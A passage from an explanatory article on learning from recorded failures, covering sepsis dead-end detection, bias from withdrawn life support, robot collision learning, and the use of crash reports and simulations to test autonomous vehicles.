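| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 hours | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 hours | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 hours | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Twenty-four hours before the end, flags were about 20 times as common among patients who died as among survivors. But survivors outnumbered the patients who died by more than nine to one, so if these rates held across the whole test group, about a third of the flagged patients would have survived. Even four hours before the end, the program flagged only one in five treatments given to patients who died.

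Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival. The flags alone do not show this, because a flag marks a high estimated risk after a treatment, and a very sick patient could have a high risk whichever of the 25 treatments they received.

The comparison between treatments is better evidence. The treatments that doctors gave had worse estimated values than the five best-rated of the 25, even among patients who recovered. Part of that gap would appear by chance, though, because even if all 25 treatments were equally good, errors in the estimates would raise some values and lower others, making the top five look better than the doctor's choice.

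The researchers also examined 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first flag, 74 of whom died. The estimated values turned sharply downwards 4 to 8 hours before the flag. The paper's introduction says this downturn came 4 to 8 hours before the doctors intervened, but its description of the graphs links the downturn to a drastic increase in fluids and vasopressors. If doctors were already increasing treatment by then, the warning would have been less useful than the lead time suggests.

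Aggressive treatments could also look deadlier than they are if doctors give them to sicker patients and the records don't show how sick those patients were. Fatemi and colleagues respond that the two groups had similar values and organ-failure scores before the turning point. This makes large differences between the groups less likely, but the scores leave out anything a doctor saw and did not chart.

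### Estimating the worst cases

Two members of the original team helped develop a more cautious version. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole distribution of possible outcomes for each treatment, not just the average. They then score the treatment by the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. Statisticians call this the *conditional value at risk*. When the only outcomes are death, scored −1, and survival, scored 0, a treatment with death probability p has

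$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = -\min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

where α is the share of outcomes counted as the worst. With α at 10%, a treatment with a 3% risk of death scores −0.3 instead of −0.03, so the limit on choosing it drops from 97% to 70%. Any treatment with a risk of 10% or more scores −1, and its limit is zero.

Killian and colleagues tested this on 6,188 sepsis patients from the newer MIMIC-IV database, 836 of whom died. The new version flagged danger an average of 10 hours earlier than the original. It also better separated patients who died from those who survived, raising the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.66 to 0.79. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died scores as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

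The earlier warnings have a drawback, since the new version also flagged survivors earlier. Worst-case scoring also probably contributes less to the improvement than the method's name suggests. With exact probabilities and only two outcomes, the score is just the ordinary risk on a stricter scale. When Killian and colleagues added only a penalty that lowers the scores of treatments missing from the log, the AUC rose to 0.77. Estimating distributions without the penalty also gave 0.77. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better-behaved estimates, which either change can provide.

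Neither team tested whether doctors who saw the warnings made better decisions. Both used records from the same hospital, so their methods could perform much worse elsewhere. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an outside evaluation of a different sepsis model that many hospitals already used. That model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Killian and colleagues do not claim that the flagged treatments cause deaths, and they say their method needs thorough validation before anyone uses it on patients.

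### States that look hopeless because treatment stopped

Suppose patients in a certain state have a 20% chance of recovery if treatment continues, but doctors consider them hopeless and stop treatment for every one of them. Every patient in the log dies, so the program gives the state a value of −1. More records from the same doctors would only make the estimate look more certain. If the doctors had continued treating 100 of 1,000 such patients, about 20 would have recovered, and the log would show that the state was not a dead-end.

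The sepsis study is exposed to this error. Its definition of death includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or a patient asked for treatment to stop. Stopping treatment was not one of the 25 choices, so the program attributed those deaths to the preceding doses of fluid and vasopressor. Fatemi and colleagues print notes from the records of three patients who died, partly to confirm that the dead-ends were real. All three sets of notes record discussions about moving to comfort care alone, and in two cases staff made or planned the change. The notes cannot establish that those patients were beyond saving, though they may well have been.

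The best evidence on this problem comes from people in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a hypothetical patient whose doctors expect at best a very poor recovery. They and his family agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens by asking at least three experts per case to judge independently what would have happened if life support had continued. The experts thought that most of the patients who died after life support was withdrawn had some potential to recover. According to HealthDay's *Study looks at recovery potential in comatose patients* (2025), the study covered 2,391 patients, and "recovery potential" meant a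 chance of at least 1%. That is a low threshold, and the estimates are guesses about events that never happened. But a state with a 1% chance of recovery is not a dead-end, and some families would want to continue life support.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the experts' judgements to train and test prediction models. Of 2,497 patients, 1,429 had unknowable outcomes because doctors had limited treatment or something else, such as organ failure, had intervened. Researchers have often counted all such patients as failures, which trains a model largely to predict when doctors limit treatment.

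Testing models only on patients with known outcomes can hide disagreements about the others. Shen and colleagues found that models could rank the known cases about equally well and still give quite different predictions for the rest. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. Tuning cannot show which model is right about the remaining patients, because their true outcomes do not exist.

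Some states do seem close to hopeless. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (2025) compared matched patients from several hospitals. It found a negligible risk that withdrawal had made a wrong prognosis come true for patients who met at least two of the European guidelines' criteria for a poor outcome. When the prognosis was unclear, withdrawal was associated with a lower chance of a good recovery. A program could therefore treat a recorded death as stronger evidence of a dead end when several independent signs had already indicated a poor outcome.

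Accidental delays can also supply the missing evidence. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injuries, reports cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation, and the patients survived and recovered well. These cases are too few and unusual to give a recovery rate, but each one shows that recovery was possible from a state that looked hopeless.

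A program trained on records of patients whose treatment was withdrawn could make the problem worse. If doctors stopped treatment earlier because of its warnings, the resulting deaths would enter the next log and appear to confirm those warnings. Fatemi and colleagues say nobody should use their method on its own to deny a patient treatment.

### Collisions that a robot learns from but never copies

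Dead-end discovery advises a person who makes the final choice, but a robot has to choose for itself, so it needs examples of what to do as well as what to avoid. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using successes and collisions for different purposes.

Their robot uses a laser scanner to cross a cluttered room without a map. The program has one part that estimates the value of actions and another, the policy, that chooses them. Collisions and successful trips both train the value estimates, so actions that led to collisions get low values. Only successful trips train the policy, which imitates each recorded action with a weight of

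$$w = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state, so the difference measures how much better or worse the action is than usual. The constant β, which was 1 in the experiment, sets how strongly that difference affects the weight. An action that is one unit worse than usual gets a weight of 0.37. The weight shrinks as actions get worse but never reaches zero, so a policy also trained on collisions would still slightly imitate the actions that caused them.

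Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training on simulated data, in which successful steps outnumbered steps from collisions by nine to one. They tested each in three simulated rooms, one of which was much harder than the others:

| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided | Collided in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successes | 82.22% | 13.11% | 30.67% |
| Offline learning from successes only | 83.27% | 12.33% | 27.40% |
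| Offline learning from everything mixed together | 80.80% | 14.80% | 32.40% |
| Collisions used only for value estimates | 85.33% | 10.89% | 25.33% |

The robot ran out of time in the remaining runs. Mixing in the collisions directly gave the worst results, and using them only for value estimates gave the best. But the differences are modest. Over 450 runs (50 tasks in each room, with three trials), the new method had about 10 fewer collisions than imitation, which chance could explain.

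Collisions made up only 1.5% of the examples that trained the new method's value estimates, but 10% of the data in direct mixing. Some of the new method's advantage over direct mixing may therefore come from training on a smaller share of collisions, rather than from keeping them out of the policy's training.

Wang and colleagues also ran the programs on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. On the courses they show, only the new method avoided every collision and reached the goal. These demonstrations are too few to give a collision rate. The training collisions came from a simulated robot of much the same kind, so the study is evidence about how to use failures that a machine could have had itself, but it doesn't test whether human failures would work as well.

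### Learning danger from careful people

A log can also contain evidence of danger when nothing went wrong, because people take more care near something that could hurt them. Young animals similarly learn to fear a predator by seeing a parent's fear, without seeing an attack.

Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, apply the idea to *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers rewards that would explain an expert's choices. Many different rewards usually fit the same choices. For example, people who always avoid a puddle and people who always avoid a mineshaft may take the same path, so an observer cannot tell from the path which hazard is deadly.

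Their experiment uses a small grid with a cliff along one edge. An expert chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, so each extra level of care halves the chance of a slip, but it also adds a fixed cost. To see how care reveals severity, suppose one slip in four at the edge ends in a fall that costs L, and each level of care costs 1. Ignoring later moves, the expert chooses c to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

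$$c + \frac{L}{4}\,2^{-c}$$

Another level of care is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than 1. An expert who stops at level 3 must think the loss from a fall is between 32 and 64, while one who stops at level 8 must think it is between 1,024 and 2,048. Although both stay on the path, their levels of care show how bad each thinks a fall would be.

Without information about care, a standard method found the cliff from 10,000 simulated runs but greatly underestimated how bad a fall was. Using that information, Hanslope and Aitchison recovered the severity from 100 simulated runs, and estimated it roughly from 10 runs by a human player. The player was one of the authors and set the level of care by holding down a key. In a driving log, a program would have to infer care from signs such as speed, but people also slow down for speed cameras and beautiful views.

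The caution people show could correct some mistakes that come from looking only at outcomes. In the 1990s pneumonia project, a program that treated the rush to get asthma patients into intensive care as a sign of caution would have learned that asthma was dangerous.

The method can reveal only dangers that people recognise. A program that learned from the behaviour of NASA's managers before the Challenger launch would have rated O-ring damage as a minor problem.

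## Turning crash records into precedents and simulations

Dead-end discovery and the robot-navigation method both need a state and an action for every step before a failure. Most crash records are codes or prose and contain neither, so a program cannot learn to steer and brake from them directly. Researchers have worked around this in two ways. They either keep the record as text and look it up as a precedent when a driving program is about to act, or rebuild the crash in a simulator, where a program can drive through it and try something else.

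### Crash reports as precedents

*The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a look-up system that judges whether a car should take a proposed action in a given street scene. The ten possible actions include stopping, accelerating, turning left and nudging right. The system labels an action *unsafe* if it would probably cause a collision, break a traffic rule or create a hazard. A *safe* action, such as stopping on an empty road, is legal and harmless but not what a sensible driver would choose. A *reasonable* action is also legal and harmless, and a sensible driver would probably choose it. The last two labels are separate because a car that never moved would be very safe but useless for transport.

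Crash reports call the vehicles "V1" and "V2" and give compass directions, whereas a car's camera shows a vehicle ahead or to the left. The system therefore first has a language model rewrite each report from one driver's viewpoint, so that V2 might become "the car in front". The model drops technical details and keeps the chain of causes.

A language model then converts each rewritten report into a *scene-action graph*, which has separate entries for the road, the driver's car and its action, the other road users and their actions, and whether there was a collision. For ordinary driving, software writes captions for clips from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving recordings, and a model sorts the captions into the same kinds of entry. The written crash reports and the sensor recordings of safe driving are then in the same format.

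To compare two scenes, the system turns each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity between a new scene q and a stored scene G is

$$S(q, G) = \sum_{t} w_t \, \max_{v,\,u} \, \cos\big(\phi(v), \phi(u)\big)$$

Here t is a type of entry (the road, the driver's car or the other road users), v and u are entries of that type in the two scenes, and φ is the embedding. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. The weights w add up to 1.

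A total similarity score can hide an important mismatch. If the road, the driver's car and the other road users have equal weight, a stored crash that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on them gets a total of 0.7, the same as a crash that scores 0.7 on all three. The first crash could involve a similar manoeuvre at a similar junction, but with a lorry where the new scene has a cyclist.

The system marks each of the closest matches as a crash or as ordinary driving, then passes them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. GPT-4o also receives the camera image, a description of the scene and the proposed action. It is instructed to compare the scene with the precedents before choosing a label. The crash reports do not change the model, so a new report can affect decisions as soon as someone adds it to the library.

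### What the precedents changed

To test the system, Patrikar and colleagues had people label 1,275 pairs of scenes and actions, 425 for each label. *Recall* is the share of the pairs with a given label that the system labelled correctly:

| Precedents available to the model | Recall on reasonable actions | Recall on unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving only | 27% | 68% |
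| Ordinary driving and crashes | 53% | 50% |

Crash reports made the model less cautious. It labeled 37% of the reasonable actions unsafe when it had no precedents, and 41% when its precedents came only from ordinary driving. Patrikar and colleagues conclude that a model with no examples of real failures classifies almost any departure from passive driving as dangerous, and that crash reports help it identify where the danger begins.

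With the full library of precedents, the model missed about 210 of the 425 unsafe actions, up from about 120 without precedents. It recognised about 120 more of the reasonable actions, but that gain does not make up for the extra misses in a system meant to prevent catastrophes. However, the labels are people's judgements of a picture and a description, and nobody knows how many of the "unsafe" actions would have ended in a crash.

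Many of the new mistakes occurred when the library had no crash closely resembling the scene. The model seemed to treat this absence as weak evidence that the action was safe. This repeats the error of trusting the clean record of the drivers who swerved at the junction, with even less evidence, because the library does not show how often anybody tried the action. A matching crash may be missing because the action is harmless, because drivers rarely attempt it, or because nobody added the report. This library held only about 1,400 reports, since the researchers could not afford to process NHTSA's full collection.

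They expect a larger library to reduce the problem. They also suggest that when the search finds nothing similar, the model should be required to reason through what could go wrong. The second idea is more promising because no library could hold every dangerous combination of conditions. It is also closer to pessimism in offline learning.

A larger library would not supply the missing exposure either. Suppose a library held all 20 crashes at the junction and a sample of 20 uneventful approaches, and that drivers braked early in about 10 of the crashes and nearly all of the uneventful approaches. A model that counted precedents would conclude that braking early ends in a crash about a third of the time, when the true figure is 1 in 100,000. The proportion of crashes among the precedents depends on what the researchers collected, so the model can use precedents to identify how an action might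 go wrong, but not to estimate how often it does.

Patrikar and colleagues also tried a version that considers alternatives. The model proposes another action, looks up precedents for it, judges it, and repeats this a few times before returning to the original action. Recall on reasonable actions stayed at 53%, and recall on safe ones rose from 58% to 66%. The share of unsafe actions that the model called reasonable fell from 36% to 24%, which is a real improvement but still high.

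Precedents also help only if the model can tell whether the cause of the old crash is present in the new scene. Patrikar and colleagues report that vision-language models struggle with lane positions, hidden objects and right of way. *CrashSight* (2026) tested eight such models with 13,000 multiple-choice questions about 250 crashes filmed by roadside cameras. The models described the scenes well but had trouble with the order and causes of events. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but Patrikar and colleagues also say their full system may be too slow to use while driving. They recommend it instead for finding dangerous moments in recorded journeys and for auditing a driving program's decisions.

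### Replaying fatal crashes

A precedent shows what happened to another driver in a similar scene, but not whether a particular driving program would have crashed there or whether braking half a second earlier would have helped. Researchers can test both in a reconstruction, though the results depend on the simulator.

*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, a 2021 study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, replayed human crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and had usable records for 91. They excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's, such as motorcycles and heavy lorries, and roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, leaving 72 crashes. An outside engineering firm worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs, witness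 statements and, where available, the cars' data recorders. The engineers did not know that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for.

Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the timing of each replay so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, Waymo's software could avoid some crashes just by keeping to the speed limit. Suppose a speeding driver covers the last 200 metres before a junction at 25 metres per second and hits a crossing car after 8 seconds. Software that keeps to a limit of 20 metres per second takes 10 seconds, and by then the other car has gone. The replay would not test how the software handles a car crossing in front of it. The researchers also started Waymo's car far enough away that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, then let the software drive as it normally would.

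They replaced the two drivers separately. The *initiator* made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and the *responder* had to deal with it. Some crashes had only one driver whom the software could replace, so the 72 crashes produced 91 simulations:

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
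| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software's perfect score in the initiator role came on the easier test. Many of the initiators had run red lights, turned across traffic without a large enough gap or drifted out of their lane, and the software avoided those crashes by not doing the same. Replacing the responder is harder because someone else creates the danger. Of the 32 crashes the software avoided in this role, 20 required no emergency braking or steering. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes one in which its car has a green light, predicts that a speeding car will run the red light, and slows down until that car has passed.

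In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. In the four milder ones, another driver turned left across its path at the last moment. The software cut the estimated risk of a serious injury from 11% to 0.7% in the best of these cases, but only from 48% to 37% in the worst.

These results have a selection bias because they compare the software only with people who crashed. Drivers who faced the same dangers and escaped are not in the fatal-crash file, so an ordinary driver might also have done better than the people in it. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem in a follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. In 16 simulated conflicts from the same city, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model driver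 prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the model driver.

The software did better than the model driver in every case, but attention alone would have removed most of the risk. The researchers note that no human driver is always attentive, so software that only matched the model driver would still improve on people. The lesson from these crashes would then be to keep watching the road, which a machine can learn without crash records.

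Engineers can also use a replay to change a driving program. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulates what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over from the software. When a simulation reveals a weakness, engineers use the simulation to develop and test a fix, and they keep the event in a library for testing later versions.

Reconstructing crashes by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. *CrashAgent* (2025) describes a program that turns NHTSA's written reports and diagrams into simulated scenes. The program then identifies who was responsible and produces a version in which the car under test behaves differently and avoids the collision. *SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also generates scenes from crash reports. It classed 88.1% of its scenes as critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for earlier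 methods. These ratings measure how dangerous the scenes are, so the scenes may still differ from the crashes in the reports. Patrikar and colleagues chose to work with the text partly because it is unclear whether simulations made from crash reports are realistic enough to support claims about safety.

### How other people would have reacted

Every replay depends on an assumption about the people whom the program did not replace. Let a be what the original driver did and o(a) what everyone else did in response. The record contains only o(a). A replay changes the driver's actions to a′ and needs o(a′), which nobody observed. The simplest solution is to assume that everyone else would have done the same:

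$$o(a') = o(a)$$

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses this approach, so the other vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the automated car does. Scanlon and colleagues also removed any evasive action the other driver took in the real crash. They describe this as generally conservative, because people often brake or swerve before a collision and the software was tested without that help.

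Replaying the other person's recorded path is conservative only when their reaction would have helped. If two drivers both swerve towards the same side of the road, they can collide even though a swerve by only one of them would have avoided the crash. A fixed path can also make a good action look bad. Suppose the simulated car brakes gently to let somebody merge, but the recorded car behind it doesn't slow down because its driver had no reason to in the original event. The replay then shows a rear-end collision that a real driver would have avoided.

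The assumption becomes less believable as the replay starts earlier. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes a method that restarts a simulation only one minimum reaction time before the failure, because an earlier restart could change the whole course of events. But a late restart can come after the mistake, when the crash is already unavoidable. The car on the icy road was in a dead-end for more than 10 seconds before it hit the stationary traffic, so a program that took control one second before the impact would find no way to avoid it, while one that took control 15 seconds before would find that braking at once stops the car in time.

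That replay would be fairly trustworthy even with the early start. The traffic ahead was not moving, so the outcome depends on the car's speed and the grip of its tyres, and can be calculated with physics. A replay of two drivers negotiating a merge is much less reliable, because the outcome depends on what the drivers would have decided.

Errors in the record also carry over into the replay. Scanlon and colleagues mostly did not know what other traffic was around, so their replays left out passing lorries that could have blocked the software's view. They ran each case five times and reported the worst result, but all five runs used the same reconstruction. Some crashes were avoided so narrowly that a slightly different speed for one of the vehicles could have caused a collision.

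### Simulated traffic that reacts

Another approach is to replace the fixed paths with simulated drivers who respond to each other. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) did this for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors had recorded every vehicle's movements. A neural network learned from the recordings to predict all the drivers' next movements from their recent ones.

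The network imitated normal driving well, but on its own it produced far too many crashes, because its small errors mattered most when cars were close together. Yan and colleagues added a check that looks for an approaching conflict. When it finds one, it usually hands the cars over to a second network, which moves them out of danger, but occasionally it lets the dangerous behaviour continue. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the simulator produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

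The simulated crash statistics closely match the real ones, partly because the researchers set the chance of letting a conflict continue to make them fit. If a crude simulator produced 121 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, preventing 99 out of every 100 at random would give the correct rate, whatever mistakes the simulated drivers had made. The simulator also reproduced how close cars came to each other in near-misses, which is better evidence of realistic behaviour because the tuning they describe was to crash statistics. The real figures for crash types and severity came from police reports, so the target omits any minor crashes that nobody reported.

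Yan and colleagues also warn that people may drive differently around an automated car. The recordings show how human drivers react to each other. If some drivers cut in more often once they learn that a robotaxi always gives way, a simulator trained on these recordings would not reproduce that change.

Even a perfect simulation of normal traffic would be a slow way to find failures, because almost nothing goes wrong in it. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around an automated vehicle to choose when to make a dangerous move. They used the idea behind the curse of rarity, that uneventful moments mostly add noise, so they removed the moments when a crash was not a realistic possibility from the training data and joined the rest together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the steps.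 Training worked on the remaining steps, but the same method made no progress when it used all the data.

The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as normal traffic did. To recover the normal crash rate, the researchers gave each crash a weight:

$$\text{estimated crash rate} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{crashes}} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here n is the number of tests, P(x) is the probability of the sequence of events x in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the trained traffic. If normal drivers make a move once in 10,000 opportunities and the trained cars make it once in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. One experiment needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million to reach the same precision, and the method was generally 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team also used it with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by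 virtual traffic.

The weighting gives the crash rate the car would have in the researchers' model of normal traffic. If that model is wrong about how people drive, the estimated crash rate will be wrong too, even though the method produces it thousands of times faster. Feng and colleagues used the dangerous traffic to test the automated car and left training it for later work. The Michigan study of near-misses then took up training.

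### Real crashes as a guide to new ones

Simulated cars that learn to cause crashes often accelerate into the car under test, as an attacker would, whereas real drivers about to crash usually notice and brake. CrashSim, the system presented in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses crash records to correct this. It combines retrieval with simulation.

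CrashSim starts with an ordinary nuScenes scene. A vision-language model picks out a nearby vehicle that could plausibly become dangerous and predicts what it might do. The system then searches a library of crashes and near-crashes, reconstructed from the SHRP 2 recordings, for one whose first two seconds of movement are similar, and uses the next six seconds as a guide. It copies how far the vehicle moved and turned at each step, rather than its position on the original road, so that the movement fits the new street. It also copies when the driver became aware of the danger and when the emergency response began. A generator trained on normal traffic then produces paths for all the surrounding vehicles, using the guide to steer the dangerous one. If no stored crash is similar enough, the generator works without a guide, so the system does not treat a missing precedent as evidence of safety.

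The crash records made the generated crashes more realistic. The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% when the researchers switched off retrieval, so using real records closed half of the gap on this measure. However, SHRP 2 contains few serious crashes, so the library probably shows how people behave before mild collisions better than how they behave before fatal ones.

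Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to make nuCrash, a collection of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios, and tested five planners on it. Some planners followed hand-written rules and others had learned from driving data. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planner was 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes and 0.58 on nuCrash. The learned planners mainly had worse collisions, while the rule-based ones tended to become jerky or fail to complete their routes. One planner that had learned by imitation drove smoothly but braked late or not at all when the car in front slowed down. These differences had not shown up in ordinary driving, which is a good reason to test planners on dangerous scenes.

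The size of the gap is harder to interpret. CrashSim built each scenario around the path that the original nuScenes car had taken, and the researchers kept the scenarios fixed for all five planners. A planner that drives more slowly than the original car may never meet the danger, and one that takes sensible evasive action may hit a vehicle whose driver would have steered away in real traffic. Peng and colleagues leave two things for future work: making the traffic more reactive and testing whether training on nuCrash would make a planner safer.

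Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, did train a driving program against crash-guided traffic. They extracted the movements of 385 road users from surveillance videos of 144 crashes and used them to judge which simulated manoeuvres resembled real unsafe driving. They then added this test of realism to two existing methods of generating dangerous traffic, CAT and SEAL. The table averages the results over seven kinds of test scene:

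| Traffic used in training | Succeeded | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT guided by real crashes | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL guided by real crashes | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Programs trained with the crash-guided versions succeeded an average of 9.2% more often in relative terms, but their crash rates barely changed. Training against dangerous traffic of any kind reduced crashes, and the real crash records mainly helped the program stay on the road while avoiding crashes. Stoler and colleagues suggest why with an example in which a program trained on unguided SEAL traffic overreacts to a merging car and hits another vehicle. Programs may learn a more proportionate response from realistic danger. All of these programs still failed more than half the time, so the results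 are weak evidence of how much crash records would help a competent driver.

### Exploration inside a model

Reconstructed crashes are attractive for training because a program can explore new actions in them, and crash a thousand times, without hurting anyone. But the crash record supplies only the starting point and one sequence of events. The simulator determines what follows each new action, using physics, recordings of other drivers and its builders' assumptions.

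Training labeled "offline" can still rely on crashes generated by exploration in a simulator rather than on human accidents. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) trained a driving program at Toyota on a fixed dataset, with no further driving during training. The dataset included many collisions, with large penalties attached, and the finished program crashed less than programs trained by imitation. The researchers had produced these collisions beforehand in a simulator built from nuScenes, by running imitation programs with random errors added and a program that chose actions completely at random.

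Two simulators can reproduce the same recorded crash exactly but differ in which actions would have prevented it. Suppose a driver kept her speed at a junction and hit a car that turned across her path. In one simulator, the turning driver never looks up, so she can avoid the crash only by braking. In the other, he is looking but misjudges the gap, and he would stop if she sounded her horn. Both fit the record because she did not sound her horn, and a log can't show what would have followed from an action nobody took. A program trained in the second simulator could learn to rely on the horn instead of braking, and it would then hit drivers who don't look up.

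## Whether human accidents resemble a machine's accidents

Anyone who trains a machine on human accidents assumes that it will face the same dangers as people and make the same mistakes, but either assumption can hold without the other. For example, a driver who turns while looking at a phone endangers other cars whether people or machines are driving them. A machine is unlikely to make that mistake in the same way, because phones don't distract it.

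A machine can learn more from crash records when the danger came from outside the car, as when another driver ran a red light, than when the driver caused the crash. A record of a drunk driver going into a ditch shows that ditches are dangerous, but not how a sensor error could put a machine in the same ditch. Hospital records have the same limitation. Sepsis threatens a patient whether a doctor or a program chooses the treatment, but an exhausted doctor who misjudges a dose makes a very different mistake from a program that uses a mistyped number in the chart.

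### Dangers from other people

A machine driver faces the same external dangers as a human one. When Scanlon and colleagues replayed fatal crashes, Waymo's software encountered other drivers who ran red lights or turned late, just as the original drivers had.

Crash reports from real automated vehicles show that much of their danger comes from other people. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports companies filed under NHTSA's order between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of the crashes to the police. They thought the automated vehicle was not the main contributor in 136 of these.

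Not all of these crashes are useful to learn from. The automated vehicle had already stopped before 61 of the 159 crashes, so it could often have done little to avoid them.

### Comparing the mix of crashes

It is harder to find out whether machines make the same mistakes as people. In 2020, IIHS researchers tried to forecast this from the causes of more than 5,000 human crashes. They concluded that sensors could prevent some driver errors, but that machines were no better equipped than people to deal with the rest (Claims Journal, 2020). Automated vehicles have now had enough crashes to compare with human ones.

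*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares human drivers' crashes with automated-vehicle crashes from every company reporting to NHTSA. Few of these companies publish their mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Jang removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, which left 2,450 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to August 2026. The human crashes came from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, which so far ends in 2024, so the comparison used the 828 automated-vehicle crashes from the same years. Up to 576 of those had no human driver on board.

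Jang had a language model read each company's account and assign a federal crash type, so that human and machine crashes could be compared in the same categories. Companies must also report scrapes that most drivers wouldn't report to the police, so Jang tried two ways of removing them. One kept only crashes with an injury above a set severity, an airbag deployment or a tow. The other used written rules for what a reasonable person would report.

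Towing is a poor sign of damage to automated vehicles because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 for the other vehicle, even though the automated vehicle was more often stationary. Jang therefore repeated the analysis with three rules about tows and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all three.

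Two differences held under every definition. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share. No type of crash was over-represented under every definition. Reversing crashes appeared over-represented by a factor of ten when any vehicle's tow counted, but none remained in the sample when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

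The single-vehicle result is more secure than the result for turns across another road user's path. Jang checked the single-vehicle result against other fields in the reports, and correcting the language model's errors made the difference larger. The result for turns had no such check, although the model would have had to miss more than half of these turns to account for the whole difference.

The comparison also can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than people, and it mostly covers one company. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes under the broader definition of "driverless" and all but one under the stricter one.

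The companies also wrote the accounts themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the language model reached that conclusion from the company's account in only 7. A program trained on these accounts could learn the same bias. The bias may also have affected the IIHS study, because Teoh and colleagues used the accounts to decide who had contributed most to each crash.

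### Comparing rates

A type of crash can become a larger share of the total while becoming less common, because

$$\frac{\text{machine's share of type } k}{\text{human share of type } k} = \frac{\text{machine's rate of type } k \,/\, \text{human rate of type } k}{\text{machine's rate of all crashes} \,/\, \text{human rate of all crashes}}$$

If a machine has a fifth as many crashes as people overall but half as many of one type, that type makes up 2.5 times as large a share of the machine's crashes as of people's.

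Waymo publishes its mileage, so both comparisons are possible for its cars. The table shows the crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles in which somebody reported an injury:

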